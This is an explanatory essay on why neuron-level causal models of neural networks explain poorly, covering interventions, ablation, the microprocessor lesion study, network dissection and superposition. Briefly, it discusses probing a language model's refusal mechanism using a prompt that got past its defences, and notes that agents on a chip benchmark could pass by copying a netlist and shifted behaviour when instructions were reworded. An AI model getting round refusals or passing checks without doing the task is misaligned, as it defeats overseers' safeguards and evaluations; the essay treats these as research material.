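# Why neuron-level causal models of a neural network explain poorly to humans, and what granularity an explanation needs

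## What is a causal model of a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program made of many small units, called neurons, that pass numbers to one another. Programmers design its layout, but training on examples determines what it does. The trained network is a mass of numbers, and nobody can simply look up the reason for an output in them. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks reach their outputs, often try to explain an output by finding which parts of the network caused it. To do this, they have to decide what counts as a part. Neurons are the obvious choice, but researchers disagree about whether they are the right one.

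### Neurons, layers and weights

A neuron takes in several numbers and puts out one. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function; a common choice replaces negative sums with zero. The number that comes out, for a given input to the network, is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, and Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the whole arrangement in two short formulas:

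a⁽⁰⁾ = x  and  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Layer zero is the input x, and each later layer's activations are a function of the previous layer's. The last layer is the output. Training adjusts the weights, which may number in the billions, until the outputs fit the examples. After that, the weights normally stay fixed.

Weights can be negative, so a neuron can respond to one pattern only when another is missing. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes such neurons, which have a positive connection to a detector of the first pattern and a negative connection to a detector of the second. A classifier of dog breeds could tell an Irish setter from a spaniel using a neuron that responds to a setter's feet when a spaniel's snout is absent. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the feet detector has a weight of 1 and an activation of 0.9, and the snout detector has a weight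 of −1 and an activation of 0.2. The neuron's activation is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Most of the research is on image classifiers and language models. An image classifier is typically a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across a picture and outputs a score for each label, such as "pedestrian". A language model is typically a transformer, which predicts the next piece of a text. Its layers alternate between attention, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), blocks of ordinary neurons that process each position separately. In papers on language models, "neuron" usually means a unit in an MLP, though some authors use the word for any coordinate of an internal vector.

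### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with rules that say how each depends on the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example, with three rules:

Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
Flame = Gas level × Igniter
Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The remaining variables are 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the cook connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done.

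These equations are only arithmetic until we add a rule for interventions, which makes the model causal. To intervene on a variable, we replace its equation with a chosen value and leave every other equation unchanged. If we set Flame to 1, by whatever means, the meat comes out rare. The gas level stays at 3, because intervening on the flame changes its effects but not its causes.

When the starting conditions vary from one occasion to the next, the model also carries probabilities. Draw an arrow into each variable from every variable that appears in its equation, and call the variables at the tails of those arrows its parents. Writing paᵢ for the parents of xᵢ, the probability of a complete state of the system is

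P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ)

with one factor per variable. The ordinary rules of probability give a longer product, in which each variable depends on all the variables before it. The short product follows because the parents screen off the rest: given their values, the other earlier variables add no information. (This holds as long as the outside influences on different variables are independent of one another.)

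The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of this formalism, writes an intervention as do(x). Its effect on the formula is to remove one factor:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(xᵢ = x′)) = ∏ⱼ≠ᵢ P(xⱼ | paⱼ)

for every state in which xᵢ equals x′, and zero for every other state. The missing factor corresponds to the equation struck out. Suppose that the gas is connected, that the cook has pressed the igniter, and that the knob stands at 0 half the time and at 3 the other half. Someone who sees a high flame can be certain that the knob is at 3. Someone who makes a high flame with kerosene and a match learns nothing about the knob, and the chance that it is at 3 remains one half.

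### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Pearl (2019), in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, sorts causal questions into three levels. The lowest level, association, covers what observing one thing tells us about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second level, intervention, covers what happens if we change something, such as doubling a price. Past sales figures alone cannot answer this, because customers may react to the new price in ways those figures do not record. The top level, the counterfactual, covers what would have happened if a past event had been different, such as whether someone's headache would have stopped without the aspirin they took. A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those at lower levels, but not necessarily those at higher levels. Even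 a controlled trial cannot answer counterfactual questions, because researchers cannot go back and observe the patients who received a drug without it.

Joshi and colleagues apply the three levels to refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. If the activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, that is evidence of association. The layer may still play no part in the refusal, because something computed earlier might cause both the activations and the refusal. If a researcher overwrites the activations and the rate of refusal changes, that is evidence from intervention. At the counterfactual level, a researcher takes one prompt that got past the model's defences and asks what change to the activations would have produced a refusal on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers often report evidence of association in language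 that only the higher levels would justify.

The most common intervention in this literature is ablation, which removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. The choice of replacement value can reverse the unit's apparent effect. In the dog example, the snout detector stood at 0.2 and the neuron it feeds at 0.7. Setting the detector to zero raises that neuron to 0.9. If the detector's average over the whole collection of pictures is 0.5, setting it to the average lowers the neuron to 0.4. The detector's reading of 0.2 therefore lowered the neuron's activation compared with a reading of zero, but raised it compared with an average reading. Both results are correct, since the first ablation shows what would have happened with no trace of a spaniel's snout and the second shows what would have happened with a typical amount of one.

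### The network as its own causal model

A neural network is already almost a complete causal model. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables set from outside the model, internal variables, a function that computes each internal variable from its parents and the background, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In a network, the input is the background, the neurons are the internal variables, and the layer formulas with their trained weights are the functions. If the input is a picture, it is safest to treat the whole picture as one variable, since neighbouring pixels are far from independent. Only the probability distribution has to come from elsewhere, because the weights do not determine which pictures or texts the network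 will receive. Any average effect of a neuron therefore depends on the chosen collection of inputs.

A neuron's value is fully determined by the weights and the values of its parents, so the factor P(xᵢ | paᵢ) puts all its probability on a single number. Chatbots do usually pick their words partly at random, but the random draw comes after the network has computed the probabilities. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) therefore leaves probability out and defines a deterministic causal model by its variables, their possible values and one mechanism per variable. It defines an intervention as replacing a variable's mechanism with a constant. A programmer can do this to a network by overwriting one activation while the program runs, and the later layers then compute their values from the altered number.

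Scientists can rarely observe and manipulate every part of the system they study. An economist cannot fix one household's spending while holding every other influence on the economy still, and a neuroscientist cannot set each cell of a living brain to a chosen value. Researchers in such fields have to infer the hidden mechanisms from data, and Bareinboim and colleagues call recovering a fully specified model "essentially hopeless" in many practical settings. They add that when the mechanisms are available, one can compute any causal fact from them. Geiger and colleagues contrast deep networks with weather, brains and economies, because only in the networks can researchers measure and manipulate the smallest variables with perfect precision.

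We can also test counterfactuals in a network. The patients in the drug trial cannot go back, but we can run a network again on the same input with one neuron changed and everything else as it was. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious. They consider counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but much of the difficulty they describe is in establishing what a pattern of activations means. A second run is enough to find what the output would have been if neuron 4,017 had been zero.

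### Explanation and the choice of variables

What has this to do with explaining anything? On an influential account due to the philosopher James Woodward, an explanation is an answer to the question "what would have been different if...?". Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a plant whose height Y depends on the water X₁ and the fertiliser X₂ it receives:

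Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U

where U stands for unknown sources of error. Nobody would call this a law of nature. It still explains the plant's height to some extent, provided that it correctly gives the change in height that would follow from a change in the water or the fertiliser. The same test weeds out irrelevant facts. In an old example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) repeats, a man takes birth control pills and does not get pregnant. The pills explain nothing, because without them he would not have got pregnant either.

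*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, 2018) applies this view to neural networks. It holds that people who want an explanation of a network's decision want to know which changes to the input would alter the output and which would not. By that standard, a model with one variable per neuron seems unbeatable, because it predicts exactly what any change to any neuron would do, on any input.

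The plant example also shows that a model's accuracy depends on its choice of variables. Pouring a whole season's water on the plant on the last day will not make it taller, so the formula fails for that intervention. Hitchcock and Woodward suggest replacing the total amount of water with a separate variable for each week. This gives the model a finer granularity, which is how finely it divides a system into variables. Whether a cause counts as direct also depends on granularity. The gas level is a direct cause of the grill's flame only because the model has no variable for anything in between.

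A causal model of a network may have a variable for every neuron, or a single variable for a whole group of neurons and weights. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) discusses higher-level models of the second kind, and the theory of causal abstraction gives the conditions under which such a model accurately represents the network. In the plant's case the finer variables gave the better explanation, but that isn't always so, which is why it makes sense to look beyond neurons.

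The what-if account alone does little to show that the rule fails. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, observes that coarse variables pass the account's test for causal relevance as well as fine physical ones do. This is enough to defend biology and psychology against the charge that their explanations are simply mistaken, but it doesn't show that a high-level explanation is better than a low-level one. The early versions of the account appear to offer no grounds for that further claim.

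A complete neuron-level causal model answers every question about a network's neurons exactly, yet people who work on networks think something better is possible. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, all the low-level causal facts about a deep network are already available, but they say these facts typically fail to convey the principles behind its behaviour. Hesse and colleagues consider the network itself to be the true causal structure, and say it is usually too complex for a person to understand. Harradon and colleagues had already concluded in 2018 that a neuron-level model is technically correct but serves poorly as an explanation.

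## Why would a correct neuron-level model explain poorly?

The 2018 paper argues for that verdict in barely half a page, using the example of a network that detects pedestrians in photographs. It accepts from the start that the network is already its own causal model, and never retracts this. So if the neuron-level model explains poorly, it does so despite being accurate and complete.

Harradon and colleagues' next premise is that no human-level concept underlies an arbitrary neuron. Some neurons may well stand for something, but a person who picks one out of the network can't assume that it stands for a head, or for anything else with a name. They offer no measurements for this at that point, but experiments on trained networks could support or refute it.

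When people say that a network recognised a pedestrian because it saw a head, they imply that removing the head would have made the network less likely to do so. The paper concludes that a user who can intervene only on neurons cannot ask what the head contributes, and that a causal model therefore needs variables "at a conceptual granularity that is meaningful to humans".

A correct neuron-level model can explain poorly for two reasons. First, its answers can be true but of little use, as when an engineer learns that neuron 4,017 caused the detection and can do little with that fact. Second, the engineer may be unable to pose the original question, which was about a head, because the model has no variable for one.

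### A detector with two neurons

A very small detector is enough to show how the trouble arises. Let H be 1 if a picture shows a head and 0 if it doesn't, and let L do the same for legs. The detector has two neurons and a score y for "pedestrian":

r₁ = H + L
r₂ = H − L
y = 1.5r₁ + 0.5r₂

(To keep the arithmetic simple, these neurons skip the step that turns negative sums into zero.) Substituting the first two lines into the third gives y = 2H + L, so a head is worth 2 points and legs are worth 1. Only four kinds of picture exist in this little world:

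| Picture | H | L | r₁ | r₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head and legs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Head only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Legs only | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a picture that shows both the head and the legs, removing the head lowers the score by 2, and removing the legs lowers it by 1. Ablating r₁, which means setting it to zero, lowers the score by 3. Ablating r₂ instead has no effect because r₂ was already zero. Neither ablation isolates the head's contribution. Ablating r₁ has the same effect as removing the head and legs together, since it leaves the neurons at (0, 0), the state that an empty picture produces.

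Zeroing a neuron can also create a state that no picture produces. For a picture with only a head, the neurons are at (1, 1), and zeroing r₁ moves them to (0, 1). Solving the first two equations for the body parts gives H = (r₁ + r₂)/2 and L = (r₁ − r₂)/2, so the new state corresponds to H = 0.5 and L = −0.5, or half a head and minus half a pair of legs. The model correctly predicts that the network gives a score of 0.5 when its neurons are forced to (0, 1), but it is hard to see what that score has to do with pedestrians. Harradon and colleagues warn more generally that the activations in a layer vary together in complicated ways, so overwriting some of them directly can create a combination that no input could, with misleading results.

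In the detector, either complaint can also arise without the other. Since r₁ counts the body parts in view, a user can understand that the score collapsed because the count went to zero, but still can't use r₁ to ask about the head alone. A user could instead paint the head out of the photograph and run the network again, which would give the right answer about the head, a fall of 2. But the account of what happened inside the network, where r₁ went from 2 to 1 and r₂ from 0 to −1, would mean no more to the user than before.

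### Missing information and missing translation

The user can still find the head's contribution by intervening only on neurons. Starting from the picture with head and legs, the user sets both neurons at once, r₁ to 1 and r₂ to −1. This removes the head by putting the network in the same state that a picture of legs alone would produce, and the score is 1.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1.

This was possible because the user could set several neurons together, which the standard theory of interventions allows, and knew which values to choose. Changing one neuron at a time would not have worked, because removing the head changes both r₁ and r₂. Ablating them in every combination would also have failed, because zeroing neither neuron, r₁ alone, r₂ alone or both gives scores of 3, 0, 3 and 0, while a headless picture scores 1.

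The neuron-level model contains all the information needed to answer a question about a head, so the statement that the user cannot ask about one is too strong if taken literally. But the user lacks a rule for translating "remove the head" into "set r₁ to 1 and r₂ to −1". The 2018 paper calls for a function from the neurons' activations to a set of concept variables, which is in effect such a translation. In the two-neuron detector, that function is the pair of equations for H and L.

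In a real network, the translation is much harder to find. A layer of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of neurons to ablate, even without considering values other than zero, so trying them all is infeasible. A rule for telling from the neurons whether there is a head may also not be enough to specify an intervention, because many states of a large layer could represent "no head" but differ in everything else they represent. The experimenter has to decide which of those states to write in.

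Harradon and colleagues also observe that a network's neurons can be changed without affecting its output, which bears on whether neurons have meanings at all. An engineer could insert two extra layers that only take weighted sums, with weights chosen so that the second exactly undoes the first. The activations between them can be almost any mixture of the earlier ones, and the output doesn't change. In the detector, the first extra layer could compute (r₁ + r₂)/2 and (r₁ − r₂)/2, and the second could turn these back into r₁ and r₂. The enlarged network gives every picture the same score, but now it has one neuron for the head and one for the legs. So we can't tell from a network's outputs whether it has a head neuron.

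The argument therefore proves only that if no neuron stands for a head, and the user has no translation, even a complete and correct neuron-level model won't let the user find out what the head contributes. So a model can be correct and complete without being a good explanation.

Evidence has to settle whether neurons in trained networks lack nameable meanings, and whether a given network computes anything that corresponds to a head. The toy detector does so by construction, but a real one might respond to the outline of a coat. Painting out the head could then still change the score a little, but there would be no internal head variable for a translation to find. Harradon and colleagues list "what part of the network detects heads?" among the questions for future work. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice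 of unit, whether neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis to test. On that view, the 2018 argument gives a reason to doubt that the neuron is the right unit, but any particular replacement needs support from experiments.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

A year earlier, Jonas and Kording (2017) had run into much the same difficulty with a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a processor that engineers understand completely, to see whether those methods would recover what the engineers already knew. The processor was the MOS 6502. It and a nearly identical chip ran the Apple I and the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. From that wiring diagram, a simulator can compute the voltage on every wire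 and the state of every transistor accurately enough to run games. Jonas and Kording used Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

They then damaged every transistor, one at a time. Each lesion, as neuroscientists call such damage, forced a transistor's input high so that it stayed on. The test was whether the system still got far enough to draw the first frame of the game. In 1,565 cases the lesion made no difference to any game, and in 1,560 it stopped all three. Another 200 lesions stopped two games and 186 stopped exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

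Those last 186 transistors look like a discovery. A similar result in an animal might lead a researcher to announce that the part in question is responsible for the behaviour, and here it would suggest that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading". Transistors carry out simple functions as parts of larger units such as adders, and none of them is specific to a game. We can learn little about what a transistor does from the fact that one game fails without it, and the pattern would probably not carry over to other games.

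Recording the chip's activity did little better. A few transistors switched on at a rate that closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but the five that Jonas and Kording present are not directly related to that brightness. A statistical method that reduced all the transistors' activity to six patterns did detect the chip's clock and the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Those findings are correct, but they don't explain how the chip computes.

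Computer science students learn such an account, and most of it leaves out individual transistors. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit work on numbers held in small stores called registers. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

The chip study is good independent support for the view that complete causal data can leave people without understanding, since it involved no neural network and no concept of a head. It also complicates the remedy, because the lesion study did use a human concept. It linked the chip's smallest parts to "Donkey Kong", which is as human a concept as "head", and the result was easy to read but misleading. It lacked intermediate concepts such as "register" and "adder". Jonas and Kording say that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip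 has them, and that lesions would have meant more if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip was running. Hu and colleagues separate causal relevance from causal role for a similar reason. An intervention can show that a behaviour depends on a component and still fit several accounts of what the component does.

### Chips, brains and trained networks

When Jonas presented the study at a workshop, some of the audience loved it and others accused the two researchers of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He objected that a chip can run any program on the same hardware, whereas in the brain "the software is the hardware". Brains also rewire themselves as they learn, behave somewhat randomly, and have spare circuits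 that take over when others fail. A small team designed the chip to exact specifications, while the brain evolved. Jonas and Kording grant most of these differences and advise caution in generalising from chips to brains. They add that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of transistor.

Some of these objections are weaker for artificial networks, because a trained network's weights normally stay fixed and its neurons behave as predictably as transistors. But a network still differs from a microprocessor. Its weights are its program, and nobody designed them, so a neuron could be far more specialised for its task than a transistor is for a game. Networks can also partly compensate for damage, as in work cited by Hu and colleagues where later components made up for some of the loss after researchers ablated parts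 of attention layers. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) considers artificial networks a better test bed than a microprocessor for the methods of brain research, because their units, like neurons in the brain, combine weighted inputs and spread the work across many cells. Even so, Lindsay finds that researchers with full knowledge of a network's low-level details can struggle to identify a satisfying mechanism.

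The Atlantic's *How Brain Scientists Forgot That Brains Have Owners* reports a different objection from Rafael Yuste of Columbia University. He thinks the gap in our knowledge lies between single neurons and behaviour, and he compares examining cells one by one to watching television a single pixel at a time. John Krakauer of Johns Hopkins replied that this only swaps "neuron" for "neural circuit" and repeats the mistake. The chip partly supports both views. The lesion study did lack that middle level, but a group of transistors is no easier to understand than a single one until somebody recognises it as an adder.

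Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran the experiment on a neural network instead of a chip, so their results don't rely on an analogy between the two. Their tiny network takes twelve numbers summarising two frames of Space Invaders and outputs one of six actions. It averages 337 points, against 148 for random play. Silencing neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than any other single lesion. This is odd, because silencing the neuron also disables that connection.

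They then silenced neurons in many different combinations and averaged the difference each neuron made, a measure called the Shapley value. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important. The single lesions had therefore given a misleading ranking, even though they covered every neuron and connection.

The ranking still did not explain anything, and Fakhar and Hilgetag say that Shapley values do not by default reveal mechanisms. The explanation came from knowing that neuron 0 is the output for "no action". One of the input neurons raises its activity, and its connection to itself lowers it. Without that self-connection, "no action" beats the other actions and the player stops moving. If the whole neuron is silenced, "no action" cannot be chosen, and play continues as usual. This explanation was possible because neuron 0 is an output, and outputs have meanings from the start, unlike neurons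 in the middle of a network.

### Whether a translation exists

AI can now do some of the translating for chips. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on hardware they did not design. Engineers describe a chip in terms of named parts, and software turns that description into a netlist, which lists the components and their connections but drops the names and hierarchy. A correct netlist predicts the chip's behaviour exactly, much as a neuron-level model predicts a network's, so the benchmark gives zero to any submission that merely copies the netlist.

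In a separate trial, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 received only the physical layout of a small accelerator of about 1,900 gates, with the internal names removed. In under ten minutes, it extracted the netlist, identified steps such as finding the largest input and adding up exponentials, and wrote a higher-level description. That description matched the original design on every output for more than 250,000 simulated clock cycles. The wiring and the model's prior knowledge of circuits were evidently enough to recover the missing vocabulary.

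Matching outputs is weak evidence of understanding, though, because a copied netlist would match just as well. Zhou and colleagues would not admit that trial to their benchmark for this reason. They saw the same problem in a task where agents had to find defects in a chip. After they reworded the instructions, the share of one agent's commands that analysed the netlist fell from 33% to 2%. The agent passed six of nine valid runs before and three of five after, a difference too small to detect in samples of that size.

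A chip's parts had names that the software discarded, but a trained network's neurons never had any, so there may be no compact description to recover. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) write that nobody they know feels that they grasp how the processing works, even with the full set of weights and operations. An "intermediate language" might one day close the gap, but they doubt that it could be short. Three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe unbeatably, even though it has 255,168 possible games, but no such short set of rules is known for Go. A network that recognises objects has to store many facts that follow from no rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below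 about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no more readable than the originals.

Lindsay is more hopeful and thinks we can reasonably expect a description shorter than a list of all the weights and activations, though perhaps not a satisfying one. In any case, Lillicrap and Kording's doubts are about describing a whole network, and someone who asks about a head needs much less than that. In the two-neuron detector, a single equation was enough to read off the head, and a network too complicated for any short summary could still have a short rule for heads.

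## Do single neurons stand for things people have names for?

The shortest possible rule for recognizing heads would be a single neuron that stands for a head. Harradon and colleagues assumed that we can't expect this of an arbitrary neuron. Other researchers have tested whether single neurons stand for such things by comparing activations with labelled pictures and texts, and by ablating neurons to see what the network then gets wrong.

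Saying that a neuron "stands for a head" can mean several things, though. The neuron may merely correlate with heads, meaning that it is usually more active when one is in view. It may respond only to heads. Or changing the neuron may change the output as adding or removing a head would. In the two-neuron detector, r₁ = H + L correlates with heads, but it responds just as much to legs, and ablating it removes the contribution of both.

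### Scoring neurons against labelled pictures

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) devised an automatic test for correlation between neurons and concepts in image classifiers. They merged several collections of pictures in which people had labelled what appeared where, mostly pixel by pixel. The merged collection covered nearly 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and their parts.

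What they tested was slightly larger than a neuron. Each grid of weights in a convolutional network produces a whole map of activations, and researchers usually call the set of neurons that share those weights a unit or a channel. For each unit, Bau and colleagues found the threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures, and they highlighted the regions above it. They then compared the highlighted regions Mₖ of unit k with the regions L꜀ that people had labelled with concept c:

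IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ ∩ L꜀| / Σ |Mₖ ∪ L꜀|

The name stands for intersection over union. The numerator counts the pixels in both regions and the denominator counts those in at least one, each summed over the pictures. If a unit highlights 100 pixels, heads cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

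This standard is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area. Still, two unrelated regions that each cover 0.5% of the pixels would score much lower by chance, about 0.0025. A unit that passes therefore almost certainly correlates with its concept, but it may also highlight many other things.

Human raters looked at the image patches that most strongly activated each unit in a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier, that was trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with a person's written description for 194 of the 256 units, or about three in four. For those 194 units, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. Most units in that layer therefore had a description that people would accept, at least for their strongest activations, which is hard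 to reconcile with a broad reading of the 2018 premise.

Training evidently lined up many concepts with individual units. A layer's neurons can be re-mixed without changing the network's output, so Bau and colleagues tested whether a different mixture would match just as many concepts. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units, which gave 256 new weighted sums containing the same information. These sums matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original units did.

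The philosopher Tim Räz is more sceptical about the labels. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (2023), he points out that the method can only choose the best concept on its list, and the right one may not be there. Even when a concept matches well, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than to an airplane. Ordinary photographs of airplanes contain both, so the overlap score can't show which one the network is responding to. Similarly, a unit that matches "head" may respond to any round shape above a pair of shoulders.

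### Units for heads

Some networks have units that match things people have names for, such as heads and airplanes. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) examined VGG-16, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. Among the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they found matches for 51 kinds of object and 22 parts of objects, with more than one unit matching "head". The training photographs had no object labels. One unit matched airplanes well enough that a simple threshold on its activation could detect them in a different collection of photographs with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

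InceptionV1, an image classifier that distinguishes about a hundred breeds of dog, has neurons for dog heads. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe one that responds to dog heads whichever way they face. They looked at the photographs that activated it most, and at synthetic images optimized to activate it as strongly as possible. They also traced the weights leading to such neurons. Over three layers, some neurons respond to heads facing left and others to heads facing right, with negative weights between the two groups. Later neurons receive positive input from both groups, so they respond to heads facing either way. Tracing the weights gives better evidence than a high overlap score because it shows how the network builds the response out of eyes, snouts and fur.

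Bau and colleagues then tested whether VGG-16 uses its object units. They zeroed units without retraining the network and measured how well it could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. The four units that mattered most for ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing those four out of 512 lowered accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%, and zeroing the 20 most important lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead zeroed the other 492 units, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%.

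These results show that the units have a causal role in recognising ski resorts, and their labels suggest that the role is a sensible one. They don't show that all of snow's effect on the network goes through the snow unit. When several units stand for the same concept, such as heads, a user who zeroes one of them leaves the others active.

The same paper includes a more direct test on a network that generates pictures of churches. Zeroing the 20 units that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in the parts of them that the trees had hidden. This comes close to intervening on only the concept "tree", but it took 20 units to remove about half of the tree pixels. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit matched windows, yet large windows often appeared in pictures where that unit had not been active.

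### Selective neurons and overall accuracy

An earlier study had seemed to show that readable neurons matter little. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit favours one class of picture:

selectivity = (μₘₐₓ − μᵣₑₛₜ) / (μₘₐₓ + μᵣₑₛₜ)

Here μₘₐₓ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μᵣₑₛₜ is its average over all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for waterfalls and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then zeroed units and measured the damage to performance over all classes. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to do less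 damage.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that removing a single unit can barely change overall accuracy but greatly reduce accuracy on particular categories. When they zeroed an AlexNet unit that responds to beds, accuracy over 365 kinds of place fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point fall in one category out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Looking for the worst-hit category exaggerates the damage somewhat, since a few categories will do badly by chance. But chance is unlikely to explain why a bed unit affected bedrooms and hostels in particular, and the 2020 study avoided the problem by choosing its important units on one set of pictures and measuring the damage on another.

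Class selectivity is also the wrong measure for identifying a neuron that detects heads. Heads appear in images of many classes, so a perfect head detector would favour no single class and score low. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they examined selectivity for classes but not for features. In VGG-16, the units that best matched concepts tended to be important for many classes.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also can't establish whether a network needs selective neurons at all, because it only tests what a trained network has come to rely on. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos penalised class selectivity during training. The networks did not need it, and learning it sometimes made them worse. A researcher who finds a readable neuron in one network therefore may not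 find its counterpart in another that does the same job.

### One neuron, several meanings

Many neurons correlate with a concept without being specific to it. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a feature common to all three and found none. The synthetic images that activate the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. Such neurons, called polysemantic, make a network's weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could concern any of 25 pairs of meanings.

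Training may produce neurons like this because they let a network store more features than it has neurons. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cars, with positive weights from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest that it saves neurons as long as the features seldom occur together.

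A small example shows how this can work. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe three features stored in two dimensions, which we can call dog, car and boat. A dog sets the two neurons to (1, 0), a car to (−0.5, 0.87) and a boat to (−0.5, −0.87). If several are present, their values add up. A later layer can read the features back with three weighted sums, replacing negative results with zero:

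dog = n₁
car = −0.5n₁ + 0.87n₂
boat = −0.5n₁ − 0.87n₂

| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | Dog reading | Car reading | Boat reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a picture contains one feature, the readings are exactly right. When it contains two, each reads at half strength, and when it contains all three, the readings are the same as for an empty picture. These errors are rare if each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, because two or more then appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000.

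Suppose an engineer notices that n₁ is high for dogs and zeroes it to see what dogs contribute. This lowers the dog reading from 1 to 0 in a picture of a dog, but it also lowers the car reading from 1 to 0.75 in a picture of a car. The neuron correlates with dogs and has a causal role in recognising them, but it is not specific to them.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues define superposition in terms of directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some rule can still read each feature back accurately enough. In the pedestrian detector, a head adds 1 to both neurons, while legs add 1 to r₁ and subtract 1 from r₂. Multiplying these values neuron by neuron and adding the results gives 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the directions don't overlap. Both neurons respond to both body parts only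 because neither feature's direction lines up with a single neuron. Re-mixing the neurons would give each feature its own neuron, but no re-mixing can do this for three features and two neurons.

A direction may have a clear meaning even when no single neuron does. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) defines a unit broadly enough to include both directions and the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks designed to separate concepts that are mixed together in individual neurons.

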